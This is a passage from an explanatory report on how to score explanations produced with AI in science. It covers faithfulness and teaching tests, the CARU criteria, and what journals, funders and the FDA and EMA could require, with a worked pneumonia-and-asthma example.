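Researchers could game this score by choosing easy experiments, such as removing a gene that every cell needs and predicting that the mouse will be ill. Somebody else should therefore choose the experiments and include some for which the rival explanations predict different results. More fundamentally, an opaque model trained on thousands of earlier interventions might predict the next one well. Its score would then show that it had learned about causes, but not that anyone could explain them.

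### Faithfulness to the model

An explanation of a model is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reaches its outputs. The usual test is to change the inputs that are important according to the explanation and see whether the output changes as expected, as the engineers did when they swapped the scanner marks on the X-rays.

Faithfulness is the property tested most often, and 56 per cent of the 617 conference papers claimed to have tested it. Practice outside the conferences seems to be less strict, since 8 of the 34 people in the survey said they had not tested faithfulness or had just assumed it.

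Blanking out part of an input can create an unrealistic case, so these tests have the same weakness as SHAP, and developers can manipulate their results in the same way. An explanation can also score well by being vague or listing nearly every input, so Moshkovitz and colleagues say that faithfulness is necessary in most cases but not sufficient.

The main problem for science is that a model can be wrong about the world, and a faithful explanation then only describes the model's mistake, as with the scanner marks.

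### Teaching people

Krenn and colleagues proposed testing understanding by teaching. A teacher, either a person or a machine, explains a scientific theory to a human student. A human referee then questions the two separately. If the referee can't tell the quality of their explanations apart in a range of situations, the teacher counts as understanding the theory. The test is meant to avoid the difficulty of applying "without exact calculations" to a computer.

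A referee who doesn't know the subject might be impressed by a fluent but wrong account, and for a new discovery there may be no referee who does know it. Krenn and Champion point out that the test can't be run on a large scale, because it needs people every time. They also describe a case that shows why the test would be useful. An AI system that Krenn built with two colleagues found more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that should in theory be more sensitive than existing ones. After half a year of analysis, the physicists could confirm the calculations but not say why the designs worked, so they would have had nothing to teach, even though the designs would score very well on performance.

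An older version of the idea replaces the referee's opinion with an exam. In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie called a system "ultra-strong" if it could teach people what it had learned and so improve their own performance. The score is a difference between two groups:

effect of explanation = average score with the explanation − average score without it

Both groups study the same examples and then answer new questions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) suggests that the strongest test of a scientific discovery would be whether scientists can then solve problems or design experiments that they could not before.

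In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) gave such an exam to 144 people. Participants had to choose the most informative first test for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit, usually one that splits the possible faults in half. One group learned from examples alone, another also read explanations written by language models, and a third also read short explanations by experts. All three groups then answered questions about circuits, blocked water pipes, and finding a number in an ordered list.

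The three groups did about equally well on all three subjects. Among the 56 people who had started well, the experts' explanations improved scores on circuits, while the language models' explanations did not. Ai and colleagues had not planned this comparison and the groups were small, so it needs repeating. The language models were from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may teach better.

The most useful finding is about having language models rate explanations, which people might do instead of running such exams. Ai and colleagues had three models, two of which had also written some of the explanations, rate them for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The models rated the machine-written explanations higher than the hand-written templates that had helped people learn in earlier studies. Some highly rated explanations made the critical error of ignoring how the circuit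 was wired, and the researchers had to remove them by hand before the trial.

Bad explanations can harm learning. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020), people who learned a simple game with an explanation unsuited to what people can take in did worse than people who had no help.

People can pass a teaching exam by learning a recipe that gives the right answers without learning why it works. Students of Ptolemy's astronomy could predict where Mars would appear, even though his explanation was false. Examiners therefore have to ask about conditions in which a plausible but false explanation would give wrong answers, and they have to take the correct answers from observation or experiment.

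### The CARU criteria

A roadmap for AI in science combines several of these ideas into a checklist. Dale, Kazeev and colleagues (2025), in *AI4X Roadmap*, list four requirements for explanations that scientists get from models, known as CARU:

- **Causality:** the explanation identifies what drives the system, in a way that experiments or simulations can test.
- **Accuracy:** both the predictions and the account of how the model made them reflect real relationships between the data and the phenomenon.
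- **Reproducibility:** the explanation stays the same across methods and experiments.
- **Understandability:** experts can connect it to the concepts of their field.

Dale and colleagues say that scientists often ignore causality and take accuracy and reproducibility for granted, which leads to "illusionary explanations". The criteria don't produce a score, because they have no scales and no rule for an explanation that meets only three. But they do suggest which tests to run: interventions for causality, faithfulness tests for part of accuracy, and teaching for understandability.

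Reproducibility is the easiest criterion to check, because a team only has to train several models and count how many of their explanations agree. If few agree, the team has good reason to distrust an explanation. Wide agreement is weaker evidence in its favour, because the models can share a mistake.

### Two explanations of one prediction

The asthma example shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose that pneumonia patients of a certain age have a 10 per cent risk of dying on an ordinary ward, and that asthma doubles this to 20 per cent. Intensive care cuts anyone's risk to a quarter. A hospital sends all its asthmatic patients to intensive care and nobody else, so 5 per cent of them die. A model trained on its records predicts a risk of 5 per cent for a patient with asthma. The records also list the ward, but the model happens to ignore it. Two people explain the prediction:

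- Ann says the risk is low because asthma halves it, from 10 per cent to 5.
- Ben says asthma doubles the risk, but intensive care cuts it to a quarter.

To test faithfulness, engineers edit the patient's record and run the model again. If they delete the asthma and leave the patient in intensive care, the model's output rises to 10 per cent. Ann's explanation predicts this, while Ben's predicts 2.5 per cent. If they instead keep the asthma and change the ward to an ordinary one, the output stays at 5 per cent. Ann's explanation predicts this too, while Ben's predicts 20 per cent.

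Doctors test interventions by looking at what happens when the same changes are made for real patients. They could learn the risk for patients without asthma in intensive care from a trial, and the risk for asthmatic patients on an ordinary ward from a second hospital that has no intensive care. The true risks are 2.5 per cent for the first group and 20 per cent for the second, so Ben is right about both and Ann about neither.

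For the teaching test, trainee doctors learn one of the explanations and then estimate the risk for 20 new patients, half of them with asthma. Suppose Ann's trainees apply her rule perfectly, while Ben's make mistakes on 4 of the 20 patients, wherever the patients come from, because his explanation takes two steps.

| Test | Ann: asthma halves the risk | Ben: intensive care lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
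| Faithfulness to the model | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Interventions on patients | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Teaching, patients from the same hospital | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Teaching, patients from the second hospital | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Ann scores higher on faithfulness and on the easier exam. She has described the model correctly, so her explanation helps predict how it will assess the next patient. But her claim about asthma is false, and a hospital could not safely act on it. Ben has explained why the patients survive, but not how the model works. Averaging all four rows into a single score would hide this difference.

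### Which scores are ready to use

Researchers can already compare AI systems by testing how well they recover hidden, altered laws. The testers know the right answer, a language model can check submissions against it fairly reliably, and new laws are easy to make, so memorising old ones doesn't help for long. The results apply to simulated worlds, though, and a system that does well there may still do badly on a messy problem in biology.

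The best available way to score an explanation's claims about the real world is to test how well it predicts the results of interventions. This test is ready to use wherever experiments are quick and cheap, as with bacteria or cultured cells, provided that the predictions are recorded before the results are known and someone other than the predictor chooses the experiments. In astronomy and climate science, the nearest substitute is usually to test the explanation on a range of data that was withheld while it was being developed.

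Faithfulness tests are ready to serve as a minimum requirement for anyone who treats an explanation of a model as a clue about the world. They shouldn't be used to rank scientific explanations, because Ann would score higher than Ben. Transfer probes that need a known state are still research tools.

Teaching exams test what people can do after receiving an explanation, so they measure what Heidari and Mohseni want from science more directly than any other score. One such exam, with 144 participants, detected no benefit across the whole group even from experts' explanations, so a reliable exam may need several hundred people. Testing that many is too slow for a leaderboard but feasible for a few important results.

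General ratings of quality, whether from language models or from people judging clarity, are the scores most likely to reward fluent but false explanations. An easy way to check any score is to write a false explanation as carefully as the real one and score both. If the false one does as well, the score isn't measuring explanation.

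## What funders, journals and regulators could change

A test that separates good explanations from bad ones changes little unless someone's job, grant or product depends on passing it. Journals, funders, regulators and universities could each impose such a requirement. Their proposals for AI in science are mostly untested, so the best evidence about what would work comes from similar past reforms.

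### Labels for results that nobody can explain

When a team publishes a drug that AI found, reviewers want proof that the drug works, but they may accept the paper even if nobody knows why it works. Heidari and Mohseni would keep that standard and also have authors state whether any human can explain why an AI-found result holds. Authors would also disclose when their argument relies on a finding that nobody understands, so that readers don't assume someone does.

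Suppose an AI system proposes a molecule for a deadly lung disease. In a trial of 2,000 patients, 15 per cent of those who take it die within a year, compared with 20 per cent of those on a placebo. Nobody knows what the molecule does in the body. The rules would apply like this:

- The team labels the finding as verified but not yet understood. Doctors can prescribe the drug as soon as regulators approve it.
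- A second team notices that the molecule binds to a certain enzyme and proposes other drugs that block the same enzyme. Its paper has to disclose that nobody has shown why the first drug works.
- Funders give priority to explaining the drug, because a hidden fault could harm many patients and other research now depends on it.
- Once biologists have explained how the drug works, the label changes to "understood".

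This drug doesn't need Heidari and Mohseni's exception for emergencies, which covers research that skips understanding altogether. In a fast-moving pandemic, for example, a government might let AI systems run the laboratory work and interpret the results without any scientist following the reasoning. People would still have to choose the goals and answer for the decisions, and trials would still be necessary. The exception's hardest condition to meet is probably democratic approval, because an emergency leaves little time for it. A parliament could decide in advance which emergencies qualify and who may declare them.

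American drug companies already use a label of this kind. US rules require a drug's prescribing information to describe how the drug works or to state that this is unknown. Lithium's manufacturers state that its mechanism as a mood stabiliser is unknown. The statement takes almost no effort to include and doesn't keep lithium from patients. But US regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970, and the statement has not been enough to get the mechanism explained.

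A label can also claim too much. Heidari and Mohseni want authors to make claims about understanding because other people can test them. Nobody can see whether a researcher formed an interpretation before consulting a chatbot, but a reviewer can ask the researcher to defend it. That test is weaker when the reviewers believe the same wrong explanation as the researcher. In 2019 Ann Lin, Jason Sheltzer and colleagues studied ten cancer drugs, some already in trials, that researchers thought they understood. They removed the drugs' supposed targets from cancer cells, and the drugs killed the cells anyway.

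The label would therefore be better if it named the evidence. Readers learn much more from "Removing the enzyme abolishes the effect" than from "understood", and other laboratories can check the claim about the enzyme.

### Whether disclosure changes what researchers do

Heidari and Mohseni also want authors to report what AI and people each did in every phase of the research, and to separate the references they have read and understood from those they only consulted. Software could check whether a disclosure is complete, but not whether it is true.

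Their own paper ends with two statements containing twelve numbered items, which gives an idea of the work involved. Heidari reports, for example, that Anthropic's Claude checked her initial list of 18 papers, added about 120 more works, and drafted some passages from points she supplied. Claude also drafted both statements from records of the sessions. This reduces the work of disclosure, but authors still have to check that the records are right.

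Earlier disclosure rules have a mixed record. Many journals require authors to state whether they will share their data. In 2022 Mirko Gabelica and colleagues requested the data behind 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share it on request, and received it for only 6.8 per cent of them. Making the promise took no effort, and journals rarely checked whether authors kept it.

Rewards may work better than statements, though the evidence conflicts. In 2014, *Psychological Science* began printing a badge on papers with open data. The share of its papers that reported open data rose from under 3 per cent to 39 per cent in the first half of 2015. A small randomised trial of badges at the medical journal *BMJ Open* later found no such effect. Psychologists were already worried about unreliable results when the journal introduced badges, which may explain some of the difference. A journal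 that introduces labels for understanding could first assign them to a random half of its papers to test whether they lead to follow-up research.

Heidari and Mohseni's proposal to give credit for explaining AI-found results goes further, because it would change what researchers gain from the work. Journals would have to accept papers that explain an existing result without reporting a new one. Mathematicians already publish such papers, including the simplified proof for 3SUM. In biology, an explanation usually requires new experiments, so it costs more and deserves more credit.

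Universities would also have to value this work when they hire. Heidari and Mohseni suggest judging researchers on a few works of their own choosing, and giving more credit for review articles and textbooks. They acknowledge that reformers have long asked universities to stop counting papers, but think the change is more urgent now that AI makes papers nearly free to produce. Journals might also have to limit how many papers each author can submit to protect reviewers' time, which would penalise productive teams along with careless ones.

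### What funders ask for and what they pay for

Heidari and Mohseni suggest that grant applicants submit an AI-use plan stating which phases of the project will use AI and how the team will continue to understand and direct the work. A team looking for antibiotics might write that a neural network will choose the compounds, that two named chemists will be able to defend the choice of training data, and that the team will test how the best three compounds kill bacteria.

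This is modeled on the data management plan, which the US National Science Foundation has required since 2011. A plan takes a few days to write, but it can easily become a page of standard phrases. Funders could make the plan matter by asking the named chemists to defend the work when the team applies for its next grant.

Paying for explanation is more direct, but when groups apply for funding, nobody knows which results will need explaining. A funder could hold back a small share of a programme's budget, perhaps 5 per cent, and award it at the end to groups that want to explain the most important results. Those groups need not include the original team, whose members may be poor judges of their own explanation.

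Some funders already pay for research on explaining AI models. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, mainly to help people decide when to rely on a system's output. In 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for AI safety research, including work on what happens inside language models. This work could give scientists better tools, but neither funder was trying to explain natural phenomena.

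Programmes for AI in science more often emphasise results or speed. Anthropic gives researchers free use of its models for "high-impact projects" in biology, physics, chemistry and other fields. Either a good predictor or a good explanation could meet that criterion. Anthropic is also a partner in the Genesis Mission, a multi-billion-dollar American programme whose stated goal is to double the productivity of the country's research within a decade. Whether that goal favours explanation depends on how the programme's managers measure productivity. If they count papers or new materials, an explanation of an existing material would add little to the total.

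Other programmes leave more room for explanation. In 2025, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency invited teams to build AI systems that propose hypotheses and test them by experiment, though a hypothesis can be about what works as well as why. Anthropic is contributing interpretability expertise as well as its models to partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, two American research organisations. OpenAI's funding for workshops on AI-generated proofs is closest to what Heidari and Mohseni have in mind, because it pays people to understand results a machine has already found.

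### What drug regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug if there is good evidence that it is safe and effective, whether or not anyone knows its mechanism. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), an FDA draft for public comment, sets out what the agency expects when a company uses an AI model to produce some of that evidence. The draft doesn't cover drug discovery, so its recommendations don't apply to a network that a company uses to find a molecule, even if nobody understands the network.

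Where the draft applies, the company has to establish the model's credibility, which the FDA defines as trust in its performance for a particular use. The company first defines the question, the model's role in answering it, and the risk. It then plans tests, runs them, reports the results, and decides whether the model is good enough for that use.

The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and on how bad a wrong decision would be. The FDA gives two invented examples:

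| Use of the model | Reliance on the model | Harm from a wrong decision | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect | High, because nothing else informs the choice | High | High |
| Checking from images whether vials contain the right amount of a drug | Low, because staff also measure a sample from each batch | High | Medium |

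For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for a description of its inputs, structure and training data, the reasons for choosing that kind of model, and its accuracy on independent data, with margins of error. A company could provide all of this for an opaque network. The FDA recognises that people may find it hard to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, but in response it asks for a detailed account of how the company built the model and doesn't ask why some patients get the side effect.

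So credibility, in the FDA's sense, is well-documented accuracy for a stated purpose. However, the FDA also recommends that companies describe how well their test data match the conditions in which they will use the model, which pushes them towards explanation. In the first example, every participant in the earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours. If quick treatment there kept some reactions mild, and the records counted only severe reactions, the model would rate such patients as low-risk and they would go home. The model for asthmatic patients made the same mistake. A company that has to justify its test data might notice the problem, but only if someone thinks about what makes a reaction severe.

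The draft seems to be the FDA's latest statement on the subject for drug companies. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* listed no final version as of June 2026. It also describes the drug centre's experience with over 500 submissions that used AI between 2016 and 2023. In July, PharmaVoice reported that the agency's policy on companies' use of AI had not changed. In November, the FDA (2026) described a regulatory framework for the technology as a key priority.

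European regulators have gone further in one area, the manufacture of medicines. The draft *Annex 22*, which the EU and the international inspectors' group PIC/S put out for comment in 2025, covers models whose errors could directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. When testing such a model, a manufacturer would have to record which input features led to each decision, using methods such as SHAP, LIME or heat maps where they apply. Someone would then have to review these features before approving the test results.

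If a camera system rejects badly filled vials, a heat map might show that its model was using the reflection of a lamp instead of the level of the liquid. The manufacturer could then fix the problem before anyone replaced the lamp and the model began to fail. This explanation of the model is useful for the same reason as finding the scanner marks in the X-rays, and it doesn't require anyone to explain why the filling machine makes mistakes. But attribution methods such as heat maps can mislead when inputs are correlated, so a reviewer who sees sensible features highlighted can't be sure that the model relies on them.

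The draft may change before it takes effect. According to the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026), it drew about 1,300 comments, and the agency expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026. In mid-November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) still described it as a draft. The draft would exclude language models from critical manufacturing, but GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that EMA is reconsidering this. If EMA allows them, it will have to decide what counts as recording the features behind a language model's decision.

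For the rest of drug development, European regulators ask for less. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), which lists ten principles agreed with the FDA, calls for developers to consider "interpretability, explainability, and predictive performance" but doesn't specify how much of each is enough. According to a note by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026), most uses of AI in a medicine's life cycle will avoid the strictest requirements of the EU's AI Act. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would require EMA to write AI guidance for several stages of drug development, including research before human trials. That would bring regulators closer to the stage where companies look for mechanisms.

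Requiring a known mechanism before approving a drug would have kept lithium and general anaesthetics from patients for decades. Regulators could instead approve the drug and require follow-up research. The FDA already does something similar with accelerated approval, in which patients get a drug on early evidence while the company completes further trials. In 2022 government inspectors found that 104 of 278 such approvals still had unfinished trials, and that 35 of these had passed their planned completion date. A requirement to find the mechanism would be even harder to enforce, since nobody can promise to discover one by a certain date. Regulators would do better to require particular experiments, such as testing whether the drug still works in cells that lack its supposed target.

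Even modest requirements have drawbacks. Tala Fakhouri, who worked on AI policy at the FDA and now works in industry, told PharmaVoice that guidance would probably take at least a year. In STAT's *A former AI regulator, now in industry* (2026), Fakhouri blames companies and the FDA for unnecessary hurdles, and criticises companies for misreading the agency's guidance. A vague demand for "explainability" would invite more of these problems. For example, companies might submit a SHAP plot with every model because it seemed safest.

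### Data, careers and collaboration

Journals and funders could reward explanation and still get little of it if scientists lack suitable data or can't work together. Channing and Ghosh argue that AI for discovery is mainly a social problem, with four barriers: a research community that communicates badly and rewards the wrong work, effort spread over hundreds of narrow applications, data scattered in incompatible formats, and computing power concentrated in a few institutions.

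Hiring and tenure committees could give more credit for building datasets. Channing and Ghosh point out that these committees give little now, even though a good dataset can support research for decades, while most models are soon replaced by slightly better ones. Their estimate that data stay useful for orders of magnitude longer than models is a guess, but protein research fits it. Laboratories have deposited structures in the Protein Data Bank since 1971, and AlphaFold could not have learned to predict structures without them.

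Better data would help prediction at least as much as explanation. Channing and Ghosh want AI to provide both, but explanation depends more on experiments, because passive measurements can't separate correlated causes. A funder that wanted explanations could pay for experiments that change one gene at a time, and could require grantees to deposit the results in a common format. The deposits should include experiments that found no effect, which laboratories often don't publish.

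Channing and Ghosh also want researchers to organise around problems that hold back many fields, as CASP did for protein structure. One of their examples is fast approximate solvers for the equations of fluids, which weather forecasters and aircraft designers both need. Current models can fail when a smooth flow turns turbulent, or when the climate moves outside the range of past records. A contest could train every entry on smooth flows and score it on turbulent ones. This would keep the single agreed score that made CASP work, but favour models that had learned something general about flow. Entrants wouldn't have to explain anything, though those who understood the flow would probably have an advantage.

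Collaboration is harder to arrange, because domain scientists and machine-learning researchers judge models differently. In one of Channing and Ghosh's examples, a model predicts rainfall accurately by learning the seasonal cycle in its training data, but a climate scientist would expect it to fail as the climate changes. They recommend teaching machine learning to all scientists and writing introductions to biology, chemistry and physics for machine-learning researchers. This seems sensible and cheap, but their main success story, CASP, is better evidence for the value of shared problems and consistent scoring than for that of joint education.

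### When explanation pays for itself

Many people in medicine and industry would object that accuracy should come first. A patient with a fatal disease needs a drug that works, and a company that finds one sooner saves lives and earns money. For many decisions the objection is right. A chemist choosing which of 300 similar molecules to make next should use the most accurate model available, because a wrong choice wastes a few days and the chemist will soon discover it in the laboratory.

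Explanation can also improve the next decision. Suppose a company has a drug candidate with a 30 per cent chance of succeeding in a $50 million trial, and success would be worth $400 million. The expected profit is 0.3 × 400 − 50, or $70 million. For another $10 million, the company could study how the drug works, which might show which patients are likely to benefit and raise the chance of success to 35 per cent. The expected profit would then be $80 million. If the study also delayed the drug by a year, success would be worth only $360 million, and the expected profit would be $66 million.

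| Plan | Chance of success | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Trial without the study | 30% | $70 million |
| Study first, no delay | 35% | $80 million |
| Study first, one-year delay | 35% | $66 million |

The study pays for itself if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points, or by more than 6 if it causes a delay. These figures are invented, but they show why a company might pay for an explanation it can get while preparing the trial, but not for one it has to wait for.

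Some evidence suggests that gains of this size are realistic. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues reported that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from first human trials to the market if genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. Such evidence works like a natural experiment, because people born with less of a protein show what blocking it might do. Genetic evidence falls well short of a full mechanism, and companies may also have treated these drugs differently. Still, the result suggests that knowing a cause can be very valuable to a company, even one with no interest in understanding for its own sake.

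A company is most likely to profit from explanation when it will make many related decisions, when failures are expensive and slow to appear, and when the experiments needed for an explanation are cheap compared with a trial. A firm planning a family of drugs against one disease meets these conditions, but one selling forecasts of tomorrow's electricity demand mostly doesn't, because it learns within a day whether it was right and can retrain its model.

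An explanation may be worth its cost to society but not to the company that pays for it. Once a company publishes a mechanism, its rivals can use it to design their own drugs, and US law doesn't allow patents on laws of nature. Companies will therefore pay for less explanation than would be best for society, which is the usual economic argument for publicly funding basic research. That argument applies especially well to AI-found drugs whose mechanisms might point to treatments for other diseases.

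A company can also work out a drug's mechanism and keep it secret. Public funders can require the groups they pay to publish, but they have no such power over private research. Regulators have a little power over it, because a company that sells a drug in the United States has to state publicly what is known about how the drug works.
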